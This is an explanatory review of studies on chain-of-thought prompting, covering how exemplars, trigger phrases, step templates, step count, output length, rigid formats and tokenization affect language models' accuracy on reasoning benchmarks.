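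Pushkin and colleagues also had each model write its own exemplars. The model attempted all the training problems, with or without the prompt "Let's think step by step", and they kept the solutions with correct final answers. The table gives the highest score for each kind of prompt across the settings they tried.

| Prompt (GSM8K accuracy in %) | Mathstral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
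| Problem only | 83.8 | 88.6 | 67.3 |
| Trigger phrase | 86.1 | 90.9 | 81.4 |
| Exemplars from GSM8K | 74.2 | 87.6 | 80.3 |
| Exemplars the model wrote from the bare problem | 83.6 | 89.6 | 77.7 |
| Exemplars the model wrote after the trigger phrase | 85.5 | 91.6 | 84.4 |

Mathstral's accuracy fell by almost 10 points with GSM8K's own exemplars, far more than chance could explain. Given only the problem, it scored nearly 7 points above the 77.1% in its developer's official report. Exemplars are still a common default in such reports, so Pushkin and colleagues warn that official scores may understate what a model can do. New methods can then look better than they are, because researchers compare them with a baseline that is too low.

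The evidence that exemplars harm Qwen is much weaker. The paper's text gives Qwen's best score with GSM8K exemplars as 83.4%, which would be 5 points below its score when given the problem alone. But the results table includes a score of 87.6% with these exemplars, a loss of only 1 point, which is well within the noise. The 83.4% figure is the best score under one of two methods of extracting the answer, although the text says the result holds for both.

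Llama needed some prompting, and a trigger phrase raised its accuracy by 14 points. Exemplars from GSM8K helped about as much. One problem mixes 9 liters of an orange drink that is two-thirds water with 15 liters of a pineapple drink that is three-fifths water, which gives 6 + 9 = 15 liters of water. Given only the problem, Llama first answered 16, reached 15 while explaining its answer, and then returned to the wrong answer. Mathstral worked through the steps before answering and got it right.

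The two extraction methods produced very different scores. The first was a rule that searched for GSM8K's notation, four number signs followed by the answer. The second prompted the model to return only its final answer as a number. The table shows the results for Qwen, including those from a prompt that also told the model how to format its answer.

| GSM8K exemplars (Qwen2.5-7B, in %) | Accuracy, rule | Outputs with no valid answer, rule | Accuracy, prompt | Accuracy, prompt, with format instruction |
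|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 96.5 | 86.9 | 83.4 |
| 2 | 14.7 | 82.4 | 85.8 | 84.0 |
| 4 | 52.8 | 39.9 | 87.6 | 82.8 |
| 8 | 72.9 | 16.1 | 86.4 | 82.7 |
| 16 | 81.1 | 4.6 | 84.5 | 81.3 |

The first and third columns of scores come from the same solutions. Under the rule, Qwen scored much higher with more exemplars, but only because it had learned where to put the number signs. Under the more forgiving method, its accuracy drifted slightly downward as exemplars were added.

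Pushkin and colleagues describe a trade-off between guidance and distraction. Exemplars guide a model to write out steps, but they also push it to imitate an unfamiliar style, follow a format and relate the new problem to the ones in the exemplars. If the model already writes good steps without exemplars, adding them only distracts it.

Their results only partly fit this account. The format instruction lowered Qwen's scores by 2 to 5 points even when the answer didn't depend on the format, but it slightly raised Mathstral's. The account also doesn't predict which model's accuracy will fall more. Qwen was more accurate on the bare problem, yet Mathstral's accuracy fell far more. Pushkin and colleagues suggest that Mathstral is better at writing out its reasoning, but they didn't measure that skill separately. Without such a measure, the trade-off can explain almost any pattern of results after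 the fact.

The self-written exemplars are the best test of whether an unfamiliar style lowers accuracy. With them, Mathstral scored 83.6%, about the same as with the problem alone and over 9 points higher than with GSM8K's exemplars. Nearly all the harm therefore came from the characteristics of the GSM8K exemplars, not from having exemplars in the prompt. Unfamiliar style is a plausible cause, but the self-written sets also left out any problem the model had got wrong, so their problems may have been easier.

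Exemplars in a model's own style don't always work best. Llama did worse with solutions it had written from the bare problem than with GSM8K's solutions, probably because some of its own gave the answer before the reasoning. It reached 84.4% with solutions it had written after the trigger phrase, 3 points more than with the trigger phrase alone. Two of the three models therefore scored best with exemplars in the prompt. Pushkin and colleagues accept that well-chosen exemplars can still help, and they object mainly to using human-written ones by default.

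They also expect that models will eventually do best with no added phrase, much as learned features replaced hand-designed ones in earlier machine learning. Their results don't show this yet, since the trigger phrase still added 2.3 points for both Mathstral and Qwen.

### Exemplars that resemble the problem too closely

None of those three models is a reasoning model like o1 or DeepSeek-R1. According to *From Harm to Help*, DeepSeek warned in its report on R1 that few-shot prompts could hurt such models, and evaluated R1 without exemplars. A simple explanation would be that the old exemplars were worse than what the models could write themselves.

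*From Harm to Help* tests this with better exemplars. For each problem, the prompt included the most similar problems from a collection of 114,000, with long solutions written by R1. The models were three from the Qwen3 series and two trained on R1's outputs. The benchmarks were AIME 2025, which has 30 problems from a contest for strong American high school students, and GPQA Diamond, which has 198 of GPQA's science questions.

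Every model did worse with exemplars on both tests. One exemplar lowered accuracy on AIME by about 6 to 16 points, and three lowered it by up to 35. On GPQA Diamond, accuracy fell by 1 to 5 points with one exemplar and 4 to 8 with three. The smaller losses on AIME amount to only two or three problems, but the decline was consistent and grew with the number of exemplars.

The paper attributes these losses to the copying and failures of transfer described earlier. In one problem, people choose seats in a row of 16 chairs so that nobody has neighbors on both sides. The exemplar's problem allowed no neighbors at all, and the model applied that stricter rule instead. An unfamiliar style can't easily explain the losses, because two of the models had trained on solutions in just this style.

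Another of the paper's examples is unconvincing because the step it treats as a mistake is correct. The problem concerns eight-digit numbers that use each digit from 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. An exemplar about splitting the same digits into two groups gave the model the idea that the digits in odd positions and those in even positions each sum to 18. Both sums must be 18 because the digits total 36 and no other split makes the number divisible by 11.

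The length of exemplars may also matter, apart from their content. *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026) reports that exemplars made from difficult problems lowered accuracy, and that using fewer of them to shorten the prompt restored it to about 68%. In another of its tests, adding exemplars helped at first, but as the prompt grew, accuracy fell below that of a chain-of-thought prompt without exemplars.

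If copying is the problem, hiding the exemplar at the right moment should help. A first attempt had the model reason with the exemplar in view, then removed it before the model wrote its answer. This recovered some of the lost accuracy but not all of it, as the exemplar had already influenced the reasoning. The full method, Insight-to-Solve (I2S), keeps the exemplar away from the reasoning too:

1. The model compares the exemplar's question with the new one and notes similarities and differences.
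2. Using this comparison and the exemplar's solution, it writes down which techniques should carry over.
3. It solves the new problem from those notes alone.

In an extended version, I2S+, the model then suggests improvements to its reasoning, reviews them and revises the reasoning, for up to three rounds. The table compares both versions with majority voting, in which the model solves the problem several times without exemplars and the most frequent answer is taken as the final one.

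| Method (AIME 2025, accuracy in %) | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exemplars, one answer | 42.0 | 50.0 | 36.0 |
| Majority of 3 answers | 46.7 | 51.3 | 39.3 |
| I2S | 48.0 | 54.0 | 41.3 |
| Majority of 32 answers | 52.0 | 62.0 | 44.7 |
| I2S+ | 51.3 | 60.0 | 42.7 |

I2S turned a loss into a gain, but it also used more computation. The paper therefore compares it with voting over three answers, which also requires the model to process the question three times. Its advantage over that baseline is less than one problem on AIME and at most 0.2 points on GPQA Diamond. Voting over 32 answers beat I2S+ on AIME for all three models, although I2S+ did better on GPQA Diamond for two of them. GPT-4.1, a model without built-in thinking, gained more from I2S, rising from 34% to 48% on AIME. I2S clearly stops exemplars from lowering accuracy, but the evidence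 that their content then helps is much weaker.

Chung and colleagues found the opposite effect in reasoning models, whose accuracy on geometry kept rising as the number of exemplars grew to 128. They propose that exemplars help when a model can follow the reasoning and take in the procedure, and that this can matter more than the quality of the solutions. This might explain why one collection of exemplars raises a model's accuracy and another lowers it, but the studies also differ in problems, length and how they chose exemplars.

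### Trigger phrases and developers' advice

Trigger phrases have lost much of their effect on reasoning models too. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) ran the GPQA Diamond questions 25 times per prompt. One prompt was to answer without explanation or thinking, and another added "Think step by step." Among models without built-in reasoning, the phrase raised average accuracy by 13.5 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 11.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o mini's 4.4-point gain was not statistically significant. Among reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini gained about 3 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 3.3, while answers took 20% to 80% longer.

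The larger gains are partly due to the comparison prompt, which discouraged the reasoning that many of these models do by default. Some models also became less consistent, which average accuracy does not show. With the phrase, the share of questions answered correctly all 25 times fell by 17.2 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 13.1 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Meincke and colleagues conclude that step-by-step prompting can introduce errors on questions a model would otherwise reliably get right.

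Developers' guidance broadly agrees about trigger phrases but not about exemplars. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, written for models such as o3 and now filed under legacy material, calls phrases like "think step by step" unnecessary. It advises users to start without exemplars and to add a few, closely matched to the instructions, only if the task needs them. OpenAI's current guide, *Using GPT-6.2*, focuses on specifying the outcome and offers no advice on exemplars.

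Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers current models including Claude Fable 5.2, comes closest to stating this view. It says that a general instruction to think thoroughly often leads to better reasoning than a step-by-step plan written by a person. But it also recommends worked examples that show a problem, the method and the answer, because these shape how the model thinks about similar problems. Google's *Thinking prompting guide* suggests starting with general instructions and giving explicit steps if those fail, and says that several examples can improve accuracy. According to *Appendix 03*, a third-party analysis, Google's general guide for its Gemini models recommends always including examples.

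The companies know their models well, but these pages don't include the test results behind their advice. The advice also covers every kind of use, and some of it, such as giving an example to show the right tone for an email, has little to do with which step template suits a math problem.

### Newer models and less familiar tasks

The studies that found the clearest harm used open models from 2024 and 2025, mostly with 14 billion parameters or fewer. Many also used GSM8K, where current models have little left to learn from exemplars. Tests on newer models and other tasks have produced more mixed results.

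*TextReasoningBench* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 on sorting texts into categories. Adding four exemplars to its chain-of-thought prompt raised its score from 86.7 to 88.1 on news topics and from 95.3 to 96.2 on the sentiment of film reviews. It gained somewhat more on subjective tasks such as detecting sarcasm, but all the gains were small. Exemplars may help with such tasks because they show how the people who labeled the data separated the categories, which a model can't work out by reasoning alone.

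*Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) tested three recent models on tracking positions in a graph whose points were labeled with the names of fruit. All three benefited substantially from exemplars, and GPT-6.1-Terra exceeded 80% accuracy with 32 of them. This shows that a current model can learn an unfamiliar task from exemplars, but it does not test chain of thought, because the prompt forbade explanations and replies were limited to 16 tokens.

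Harm from imitating a style also doesn't imply harm from following an algorithm designed for the task. GSM8K's exemplars mainly share a way of writing solutions, not an algorithm, because each problem needs its own sequence of operations. Imitating that style seems to have hurt Mathstral. A template for keeping a running count offers a different kind of help. In Stechly and colleagues' tests, for example, exemplars with a complete algorithm for stacking blocks helped GPT-4 considerably.

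*In-Context Examples Suppress Scientific Knowledge Recall in LLMs* (2026) compares the effects of suitable and unsuitable procedures on a newer model, GPT-5.2. The model solved calculation tasks from five sciences after seeing ten worked solutions, each with the formula and the arithmetic. The solutions came either from the same task or from other tasks in the same science.

| Worked solutions (GPT-5.2, accuracy in %) | Economics | Chemistry | Physics | Biology | Geoscience |
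|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From other tasks in the same science | 77.5 | 62.2 | 85.6 | 69.2 | 66.9 |
| From the same task | 99.7 | 98.9 | 99.4 | 99.2 | 98.6 |

The model did worse with correct solutions from other tasks as exemplars than with no exemplars. This supports the view that exemplars can interfere with what a capable model can already do. But the same model was almost perfect when the exemplars contained the procedure that the problem required, so a supplied method could still help it.

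## Why a correct template can lower accuracy

A step template can be correct for a task and still make a model worse at it. The most direct evidence comes from Zhang, Cao and colleagues, who wrote two templates for each task, one they judged optimal and one they judged correct but inferior. With the inferior templates, GPT-4o solved a third of the problems, compared with 87% when it chose its own steps. Some of the causes are visible in the prompts, but others are harder to separate from the effects of the number of steps, the length of the output and the way the input is split into tokens.

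### Two templates for each task

The larger of their two experiments used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. It covered nine tasks at four input lengths. The four prompts were the two templates, the question alone, and the question with "Think step by step", which lets the model choose the template. Each combination of task, length and prompt was run on 1,000 problems, for 144,000 runs in all.

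| Task | Template judged optimal | Inferior template |
|---|---|---|
| Parity check: does a letter occur an even number of times? | Keep a running count | Write yes or no for each letter, then decide |
| Even pairs: how many times does "ab" or "ba" occur? | Raise a running count when a letter differs from the next | Write true or false for each pair, then count the trues |
| Cycle navigation: where do moves around a ring of five end? | Update the position after each move | Convert the moves to 0, 1 and −1, then add them all |
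| Reverse a list | Put each letter at the front of a new string and display it | Move each letter to the back of the list until all have moved |
| Equal number: are there at least as many 0s as 1s at every point? | Keep a running difference | Recount both digits at every point |
| Palindrome: does the second half mirror the first? | Reverse the first half and compare | Compare the outermost letters, remove them and rewrite both halves |
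| Odds first: letters in odd positions, then the rest | Move odd-position letters to a new list, displaying both lists at each step | Label each position odd or even, then join the two groups |
| Sort a list | Insert each letter into a separate sorted list | Insert each letter into the sorted part of the same list, using a place counter |
| Duplicate a list | Copy it and append the copy | Copy it letter by letter, twice |

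The results below are for the shortest inputs of each task.

| Task and input length (GPT-4o mini, accuracy in %) | Bare question | Self-chosen | Optimal | Inferior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity check, 20 | 57.9 | 88.1 | 95.3 | 49.9 |
| Even pairs, 10 | 59.9 | 70.7 | 98.6 | 78.9 |
| Cycle navigation, 30 | 70.1 | 75.3 | 84.7 | 26.6 |
| Reverse a list, 10 | 40.5 | 49.0 | 55.1 | 30.9 |
| Equal number, 20 | 87.3 | 96.2 | 99.0 | 90.1 |
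| Palindrome, 25 | 91.9 | 91.3 | 97.8 | 71.3 |
| Odds first, 8 | 22.9 | 24.6 | 65.4 | 2.0 |
| Sort a list, 8 | 33.4 | 28.1 | 39.8 | 29.4 |
| Duplicate a list, 40 | 62.7 | 73.2 | 73.8 | 66.3 |
| Average over all tasks and lengths | 46.4 | 51.8 | 66.2 | 40.6 |

The optimal template scored highest in all 36 combinations of task and length. Its lead over the self-chosen template was sometimes trivial, such as 0.6 points on duplicating a list, which is well within the noise. On average, the inferior templates did worse than the bare question, which allowed the model to write out steps. But the inferior templates beat the self-chosen template at every length of the sorting task, and on the even pairs task with 10 letters. On sorting, "Think step by step" lowered accuracy at every length.

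The smaller experiment used the web version of GPT-4o on six tasks, and each score is based on 50 problems. In this experiment, the first column's prompt did forbid intermediate steps. The table also includes the two search methods, Tree of Thoughts and Graph of Thoughts.

| Task (GPT-4o, accuracy in %) | No steps | Self-chosen | Tree search | Graph search | Optimal | Inferior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
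| Modular arithmetic, regular | 22 | 96 | 92 | 100 | 100 | 44 |
| Parity check | 58 | 94 | 90 | 98 | 100 | 42 |
| Cycle navigation | 50 | 78 | 92 | 90 | 100 | 26 |
| Stack manipulation | 0 | 92 | 36 | 72 | 96 | 0 |
| Reverse a list | 48 | 80 | 88 | 92 | 96 | 38 |
| Modular arithmetic, context-free | 0 | 82 | 78 | 88 | 94 | 50 |
| Average | 30 | 87 | 79 | 90 | 98 | 33 |

Zhang, Cao and colleagues advise users to supply a template only if they are reasonably confident in it, and otherwise to rely on the model's own heuristics. How confident they need to be depends on how much a wrong template lowers accuracy. With GPT-4o, the optimal templates scored 11 points higher than the self-chosen ones and the inferior templates scored 54 points lower, so a user choosing between two such templates would have to pick the better one about 83% of the time to match the self-chosen templates' average accuracy.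 With GPT-4o mini, the gain was 14 points and the loss 11, so picking correctly 44% of the time would be enough.

### Four ways a template can fail

The simplest failure is that the model never writes down a running value it needs. With the yes-or-no template for parity, GPT-4o mini scored between 49.9% and 51.2% at every length, no better than guessing. Cycle navigation failed in the same way, because the model converted the moves to 0, 1 and −1 and then had to add 30 or more numbers at once. Its accuracy fell from 26.6% with 30 moves to 20.5% with 60, where guessing would score 20%. Given only the question, the model had scored 70.1% with 30 moves, so the template replaced a method it could already use.

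A test on ciphers shows more directly that the recorded values matter. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, had GPT-4 decode words in which every letter had moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet (with a shift of 13, "stay" becomes "fgnl"). Given an exemplar that decoded one letter per line, GPT-4 got 32% of the words right on average. Without written steps, it got none right at most shifts. When it was told to work out every letter but write an asterisk in its place, accuracy fell back to about the level without steps, even though the number of lines had not changed.

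A template can also contain a subtask that the model can't do in one step. Zhang, Cao and colleagues call this "recursive reasoning", because the subtask needs its own chain of thought. In the inferior template for the equal-number task, the model recounts the 0s and 1s from the beginning at each digit, although it could just update the previous count. Accuracy with 20 digits was 90.1%, compared with 99.0% for the running-difference template.

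The subtask may be hard to spot. In the cipher test, a line such as "f → s" looks like a single step, but it requires moving 13 places through the alphabet. GPT-4's accuracy generally fell as the shift grew from 1 to 12, then recovered towards 25, where moving one place in the other direction gives the same letter. The model did better when the template had it convert each letter to a number, do the subtraction and convert the result back. It was almost perfect on an equivalent task that used numbers throughout, so it could do the arithmetic but struggled with the steps the letter template left out.

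Zhang, Cao and colleagues' third explanation is redundant text, which fills the context with material the model doesn't need. The palindrome task fits this explanation best. For two matching 12-letter halves, the inferior template produces over 150 letters of copied lists, compared with 36 for the optimal one. The inferior template otherwise looks good, because each comparison is easy and the remaining letters are always written down, while the optimal template has the model reverse half the list in a single step. Someone choosing a template that records the current state and keeps the steps small would have picked the inferior one, which scored 26 points lower. But rewriting lists isn't always harmful, since the optimal template for the odds first task also writes out two lists after every letter.

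In the fourth failure, the steps restate the task without advancing it. Zhang, Cao and colleagues call this "fake" reasoning and illustrate it with a template the model chose for itself. Asked to reverse 15 letters, the model planned to start with the original list, reverse the order, write the reversed list and join the letters. It did all the reversing in one step, which succeeded, but it dropped two letters when it joined them into a string. With the optimal template, the model builds the answer as a string from the start, so it has nothing to join at the end.

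A template that only restates the task does no harm if the model can do the task in one go. The optimal template for duplicating a list is little more than "copy the list and append the copy", and the model scored about as well with it as with its own steps.

### Whether the templates were correct, and whether the model followed them

At least one of the inferior templates is wrong. It has the model reverse a list by moving the first letter to the back, then the next, until every letter has moved, which returns the list to its original order. In the paper's example, the model carried out these moves, said the list was reversed, and then wrote the correct reversal, which its steps had not produced. Its answer was marked wrong only because it dropped a letter when joining the letters. This template's low scores therefore don't measure how much a correct but inferior method lowers accuracy.

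The 2.0% accuracy on odds first may come from the model misreading which letters count as odd. In all four prompts, the example turns "abcd" into "bdac", which is correct only if positions are counted from zero. The optimal template refers to letters whose "index" is odd, a programming term that suggests counting from zero. The inferior one refers to letters in an "odd position", and a model that counts the first letter as position one would get "acbd". A misreading would also explain why accuracy was far below the 22.9% for the bare question and barely changed with length (2.0% with 8 letters, 1.2% with 15).

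Supplying a template doesn't guarantee that the model uses it. Zhang, Cao and colleagues show a successful answer for even pairs where the optimal template told the model to output the running count. The model instead wrote "increment" or "no increment" for each letter and counted the increments at the end, as in the inferior template, but still got the right answer, 9. In their example of the inferior template failing on the same list, the model numbered the trues as it went, without being told to, and ended with 7. They don't report how often the models followed the templates, so the averages compare the instructions and not necessarily the steps the models wrote.

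The researchers wrote the inferior templates themselves, so these experiments can show how much a bad template lowers accuracy, but not how often a model would choose one. They also did not search for the optimal templates, so better ones may exist. According to the paper's abstract, optimal prompts give an improvement of over 50%. The largest gain over a self-chosen template in its tables is 42 points, for odds first with 10 letters, so the figure in the abstract must be a relative gain or a comparison with the inferior templates.

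### Why searching for answers didn't reliably help

Both search methods let the model choose the template, so neither should add a running count that the template omits, although graph search might correct calculation errors. The results only partly fit this argument. Zhang, Cao and colleagues write that both methods improved on plain chain of thought, but tree search did worse on four of the six tasks and lowered average accuracy from 87% to 79%. Most of that loss came from stack manipulation, where accuracy fell from 92% to 36%. Graph search did better on every task except stack manipulation and raised the average to 90%. Zhang, Cao and colleagues attribute the gains to corrected calculations, but they don't count which errors each method fixed.

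Tree search and graph search ran only on templates the model chose, which were mostly good already. Neither was run on one of the inferior templates, so the experiment doesn't test whether more searching could make up for a template known to be bad.

### Too many steps or too few

Some of the paired templates differ in the number of steps as well as in what each step records, and too few or too many steps can lower accuracy. *The Impact of Reasoning Step Length on Large Language Models* (2024) found that GPT-3.5 Turbo became more accurate on all the datasets tested as the reasoning in its exemplars grew by up to six steps. *When More is Less* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that accuracy rises with the number of steps up to a point and then falls.

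They model the accuracy of a solution with *N* steps as

*A*(*N*) = *α* [(1 − *σ*)(1 − *E*)]ᴺ,

where *σ* is the chance of choosing the wrong subtask at a step, *E* is the chance of solving it incorrectly, and *α* is a constant. In the simplest version, *E* = *T*/(*NM*), where *T* is the number of operations in the problem and *M* is roughly the number the model can handle in one step. More steps make each subtask easier, but they also add chances to go wrong. Suppose a problem has 24 operations, *M* is 30, *σ* is 2% and *α* is 1. The formula then gives an accuracy of 20% with one step, 38% with five and 27% with 24.

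For each model, Wu and colleagues also sampled 60 solutions of varied length to each of 30 hard competition problems. The most accurate length was 14 steps for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 4 steps for Qwen2.5-72B. A single template could therefore have steps too small for a large model and too big for a small one.

This evidence doesn't prove that extra steps cause errors, because a model that has already made an error may write more while it backtracks. The same problem affects *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025), in which reasoning models answered each question several times. On math benchmarks, the shortest answer was more accurate than a random one by 2.2 to 15.7 points on average, and the longest was less accurate. *Critical Thinking* (2025) found that each pairing of model and task had its own best length, and named backtracking as a possible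 reason that accuracy fell beyond that length.

Stopping the same solution at different points gives better evidence. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) scored reasoning models as if they had stopped as soon as they first reached the correct answer. This raised accuracy, so the models sometimes found the correct answer and then changed it as they kept reasoning. The method requires knowing the correct answer in advance, so it can measure this loss of accuracy but not prevent it.

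Wu and colleagues controlled the number of steps directly by training small GPT-2 models to add long lists of numbers. On problems with 24 additions, a model scored 96% with 5 steps, 89% with 12 and 68% with 24. But each step copied out all the remaining numbers, so solutions with more steps contained far more copying. This extra copying may explain part of the decline.

The number of steps could help explain the palindrome results, where the inferior template has many more steps than the optimal one, and the smaller loss in duplicating a list letter by letter. It can't explain the results on even pairs or parity, because both templates for each task have one step per letter, yet accuracy differed by 45 points on parity with 20 letters.

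### Output length on its own

Lee, Che and Peng (2025), in *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?*, go further and conclude that the length of a chain of thought affects accuracy far more than its composition does. They tested five models from 2024 on math problems with 31 prompts, some of which asked for only bullet points, only equations, no proper grammar or a limited number of words. When they plotted accuracy against the average number of tokens, most of the prompts fell close to a single curve.

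On 500 college-level math questions, GPT-4o scored 42% when it gave only the final answer, in about 10 tokens. It scored 81% with "Think step by step" (586 tokens), 79% with only numbers and equations (222 tokens) and 79% with bad grammar (189 tokens). Responses of about 200 tokens achieved most of the improvement, and the wording around the calculations hardly mattered.

Lee and colleagues also propose that every problem has a threshold, the minimum number of tokens the model needs to solve it with any reasonable prompt. Using these thresholds to predict whether an answer was right worked for about 90% to 97% of answers. But Lee and colleagues chose each threshold to fit the same 31 answers they tested it on. A problem the model always solves also counts as perfectly predicted, which makes the hypothesis look better on easy benchmarks.

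Lee and colleagues' results include exceptions to the pattern. Llama 3.3 70B scored 63% with only numbers and equations, using 304 tokens, but 70% with bullet points, using 194. They accept that the pattern should hold only for reasonably informative reasoning. None of their prompts prescribed what each step should record, so the models could shorten their own methods without having to replace them. In the parity task, a number takes up about as much space as a yes or no, so length can't explain the difference between 95.3% and 49.9%.

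### Rigid formats

A template may also fail because its format takes a lot of work to fill in. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, asked models to solve 100 hard competition problems while filling in a JSON form with fields for the problem's meaning, the known values, the approach, each step with a check, and the answer. A second prompt asked for the same content in ordinary prose, to separate the effect of the format from the effect of the extra content. The table gives averages over three runs.

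| Model (accuracy in %) | "Think step by step" | Detailed prose | JSON form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 88.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7 | 80.7 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.3 | 53.7 | 34.3 |

Much of Haiku's loss came from the token limit. Nearly half its JSON answers reached the limit of 2,048 tokens, and raising the limit to 8,192 brought accuracy back up to 84.0%. GPT-4o mini's answers never reached the limit, and raising it barely helped. Its accuracy recovered when the model could reason freely first and fill in the form afterwards. In a separate set of runs, it scored 56.7% this way, 37.4% when it did both at once, and 59.6% with no form.

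Fan concludes that a rigid format competes with reasoning for limited capacity, so models with spare capacity can follow it without losing accuracy. Sonnet's stable scores are the main evidence that spare capacity helps, but they did not fully replicate. In later runs, Sonnet scored 60% and 63% with the full JSON form, while its other scores stayed the same. Fan attributes the difference to a change in how the provider served the model. Until someone repeats the test, it is unclear whether strong models are unaffected.

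The prose column is more relevant to step templates. GPT-4o mini lost almost 9 points when given correct instructions that imposed no format and only asked it to write down extra things. The same prompt didn't affect Sonnet. A general-purpose template that tells the model to restate the problem, list the known values and check every step can therefore lower a weaker model's accuracy, even though each instruction is sensible.

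Zhang, Cao and colleagues asked for the final answer in the same short notation in every prompt for a given task, so formatting can't explain the differences in accuracy between their templates.

### Tokens and familiar steps

A good template can fail if the model can't easily identify the items it has to process. Zhang, Cao and You (2024), in *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization*, had GPT-4o mini count the a's in strings of a's and b's. In a plain string such as "abaab", several letters usually merge into one token, and the input doesn't directly show which letters that token contains. Quotation marks and commas between the letters give each letter its own token. The table compares the two formats, with and without a supplied template that keeps a running count.

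| Letters (GPT-4o mini, accuracy in %) | Plain, no steps | Plain, running count | Quoted, no steps | Quoted, running count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–20 | 30.1 | 45.7 | 50.7 | 96.8 |
| 20–30 | 15.1 | 9.1 | 15.8 | 81.6 |
| 30–40 | 6.4 | 2.0 | 7.9 | 56.1 |

The running count did worse than no steps on plain strings of more than 20 letters, although the same method worked so well for parity. When each letter was a separate token, it raised accuracy by 66 points on strings of 20 to 30 letters. The value of a template can therefore depend on a seemingly trivial detail, such as how the input is split into tokens.

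The best format also differs between models. On strings of 10 to 20 letters, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 86.3% with plain strings, 93.0% with quoted letters and 94.9% with commas alone. Zhang, Cao and You suspect that the quotation marks made Claude's reasoning too long.

The later experiments by Zhang, Cao and colleagues used separated items throughout, so tokenization doesn't explain why one template beat another. But tokenization can affect accuracy more than the template does. In a side test on sorting 5 to 10 items, separating the items raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy with self-chosen steps from 24.4% to 54.2%, and then supplying a template added another 10.5 points.

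Familiarity might matter as well, since models have seen some procedures far more often than others in training. In the cipher test, accuracy spiked at a shift of 13, although it should have been lowest there because that shift puts each letter furthest from the original, counting in either direction. A shift of 13 is by far the most common on the internet, where people use it to hide spoilers and puzzle answers.

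With a shift of 13, GPT-4 did not always need its written steps. Prabhakar and colleagues tested it on 100 improbable strings of letters, for which guessing a likely word doesn't help much. It gave the correct final answer despite an error in the decoded letters in 19 cases, compared with only one case at a shift of 4. They suggest that the model could partly recall the answer to a familiar cipher. This shows that familiarity with a task can make up for faulty steps, but it is only indirect evidence that an unfamiliar step format causes errors. A direct test would compare two equally informative formats for the same task, one common in training data and one rare.

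### Whether larger models are more exposed

Larger models might be less vulnerable to a bad template because they can do more without writing out steps, or more vulnerable because they follow their written steps more closely. Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, measured how closely 25 open-weight models with up to 14 billion parameters follow their written steps. In the task, four boxes hold the letters A to D, and the model works through a list of 2 to 24 swaps, writing the full arrangement after each one. Xin replaced one of these arrangements with a wrong but possible one and let the model continue.

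The smallest Qwen3 models, with 0.6 billion parameters, gave an answer that followed from the altered arrangement in 16% to 18% of cases, compared with 97% to 100% for the 14-billion-parameter models. Part of this increase reflects skill, because a model that can't track swaps can't carry an error forward correctly either. But among capable models, the increase with size remained when Xin counted only problems on which the model's own steps had been correct up to the alteration. No model repaired the error and returned to the true arrangements in more than 6% of cases.

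Altering a step puts a wrong value in a good template, so it doesn't test a bad template with correct values. Xin's results without written steps are closer to a test of a template that records nothing useful. With four or more swaps, every capable model was at chance when it had to answer directly. Qwen3-14B solved 99.7% of the 24-swap problems when it wrote the arrangements, so it could lose almost all of that accuracy with a template that left them out. Qwen3-0.6B scored only 2.7% with the arrangements, so it had almost no accuracy to lose. On tasks that are too long to do internally, better models can therefore lose more percentage points from such a template.

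On shorter problems, larger models can partly compensate for missing steps. With two swaps and no written steps, accuracy rose from 9% for the smallest post-trained Qwen3 model to 58% for the largest. Larger models can also recover from some errors when the question still contains the information they need. Xin cites a 2026 study of 13 models in which larger ones lost much less accuracy when someone inserted errors into their mathematical reasoning. An arithmetic slip contradicts the numbers in the problem, so a capable model can recalculate. Recovering from a wrong arrangement of boxes is harder because the model would have to ignore what it has written and repeat every earlier swap.

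Xin turned off Qwen3's thinking mode, and Zhang, Cao and colleagues tested models that had no thinking mode. A model that thinks before replying might solve the problem its own way and then fill in the prescribed steps, much as GPT-4o mini's accuracy recovered when it filled in Fan's form after solving the problem. Fan tested this with Claude Opus 4.7 on 133 competition problems. Extended thinking raised its accuracy with the JSON form from 91.0% to 94.7%, a difference of only five problems.

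## How models choose a template when none is supplied

Most prompts leave the step template to the model. Zhang and Ding wrote that models "often find relevant templates using heuristics", but they didn't test this claim or name any heuristics. Other studies have recorded which methods models use when nobody prescribes one. Their results suggest that training gives each model strong defaults, and that familiar wording can trigger a method that doesn't fit the problem. There is weaker evidence that models also compare methods.

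### Three explanations and what they predict

A model might choose a method from surface cues, such as certain words or a familiar kind of story, regardless of what the problem requires. It could also repeat the procedure that was most common in its training. Or it could trade off how much work each method takes against how likely the method is to succeed. These explanations lead to different predictions.

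| Situation | Surface cues | Most common procedure | Cost against benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same problem, new wording | Method can change | Method stays the same | Method stays the same |
| New problem, almost the same wording | Method stays the same | Method stays the same | Method changes if another now works better |
| Usual method is less accurate than another the model knows | Model keeps it while the cue is there | Model keeps it | Model switches |
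| Problem grows and the usual method takes more work | Method changes only if size is itself a cue | Method stays the same | Model switches once another method is cheaper |

These explanations overlap. A cue can only trigger a method the model has already learned. If people usually solve long logic puzzles by elimination, a model that associates long lists with elimination will save effort without estimating how much each method takes.

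Choosing a template is also different from choosing the next step. A template might require one new fact per line, but the model may be able to derive several facts at any point, and only some lead to the answer. Studies of how models choose among these facts usually supply exemplars, so they provide little evidence about how models choose a template themselves.

### Default strategies

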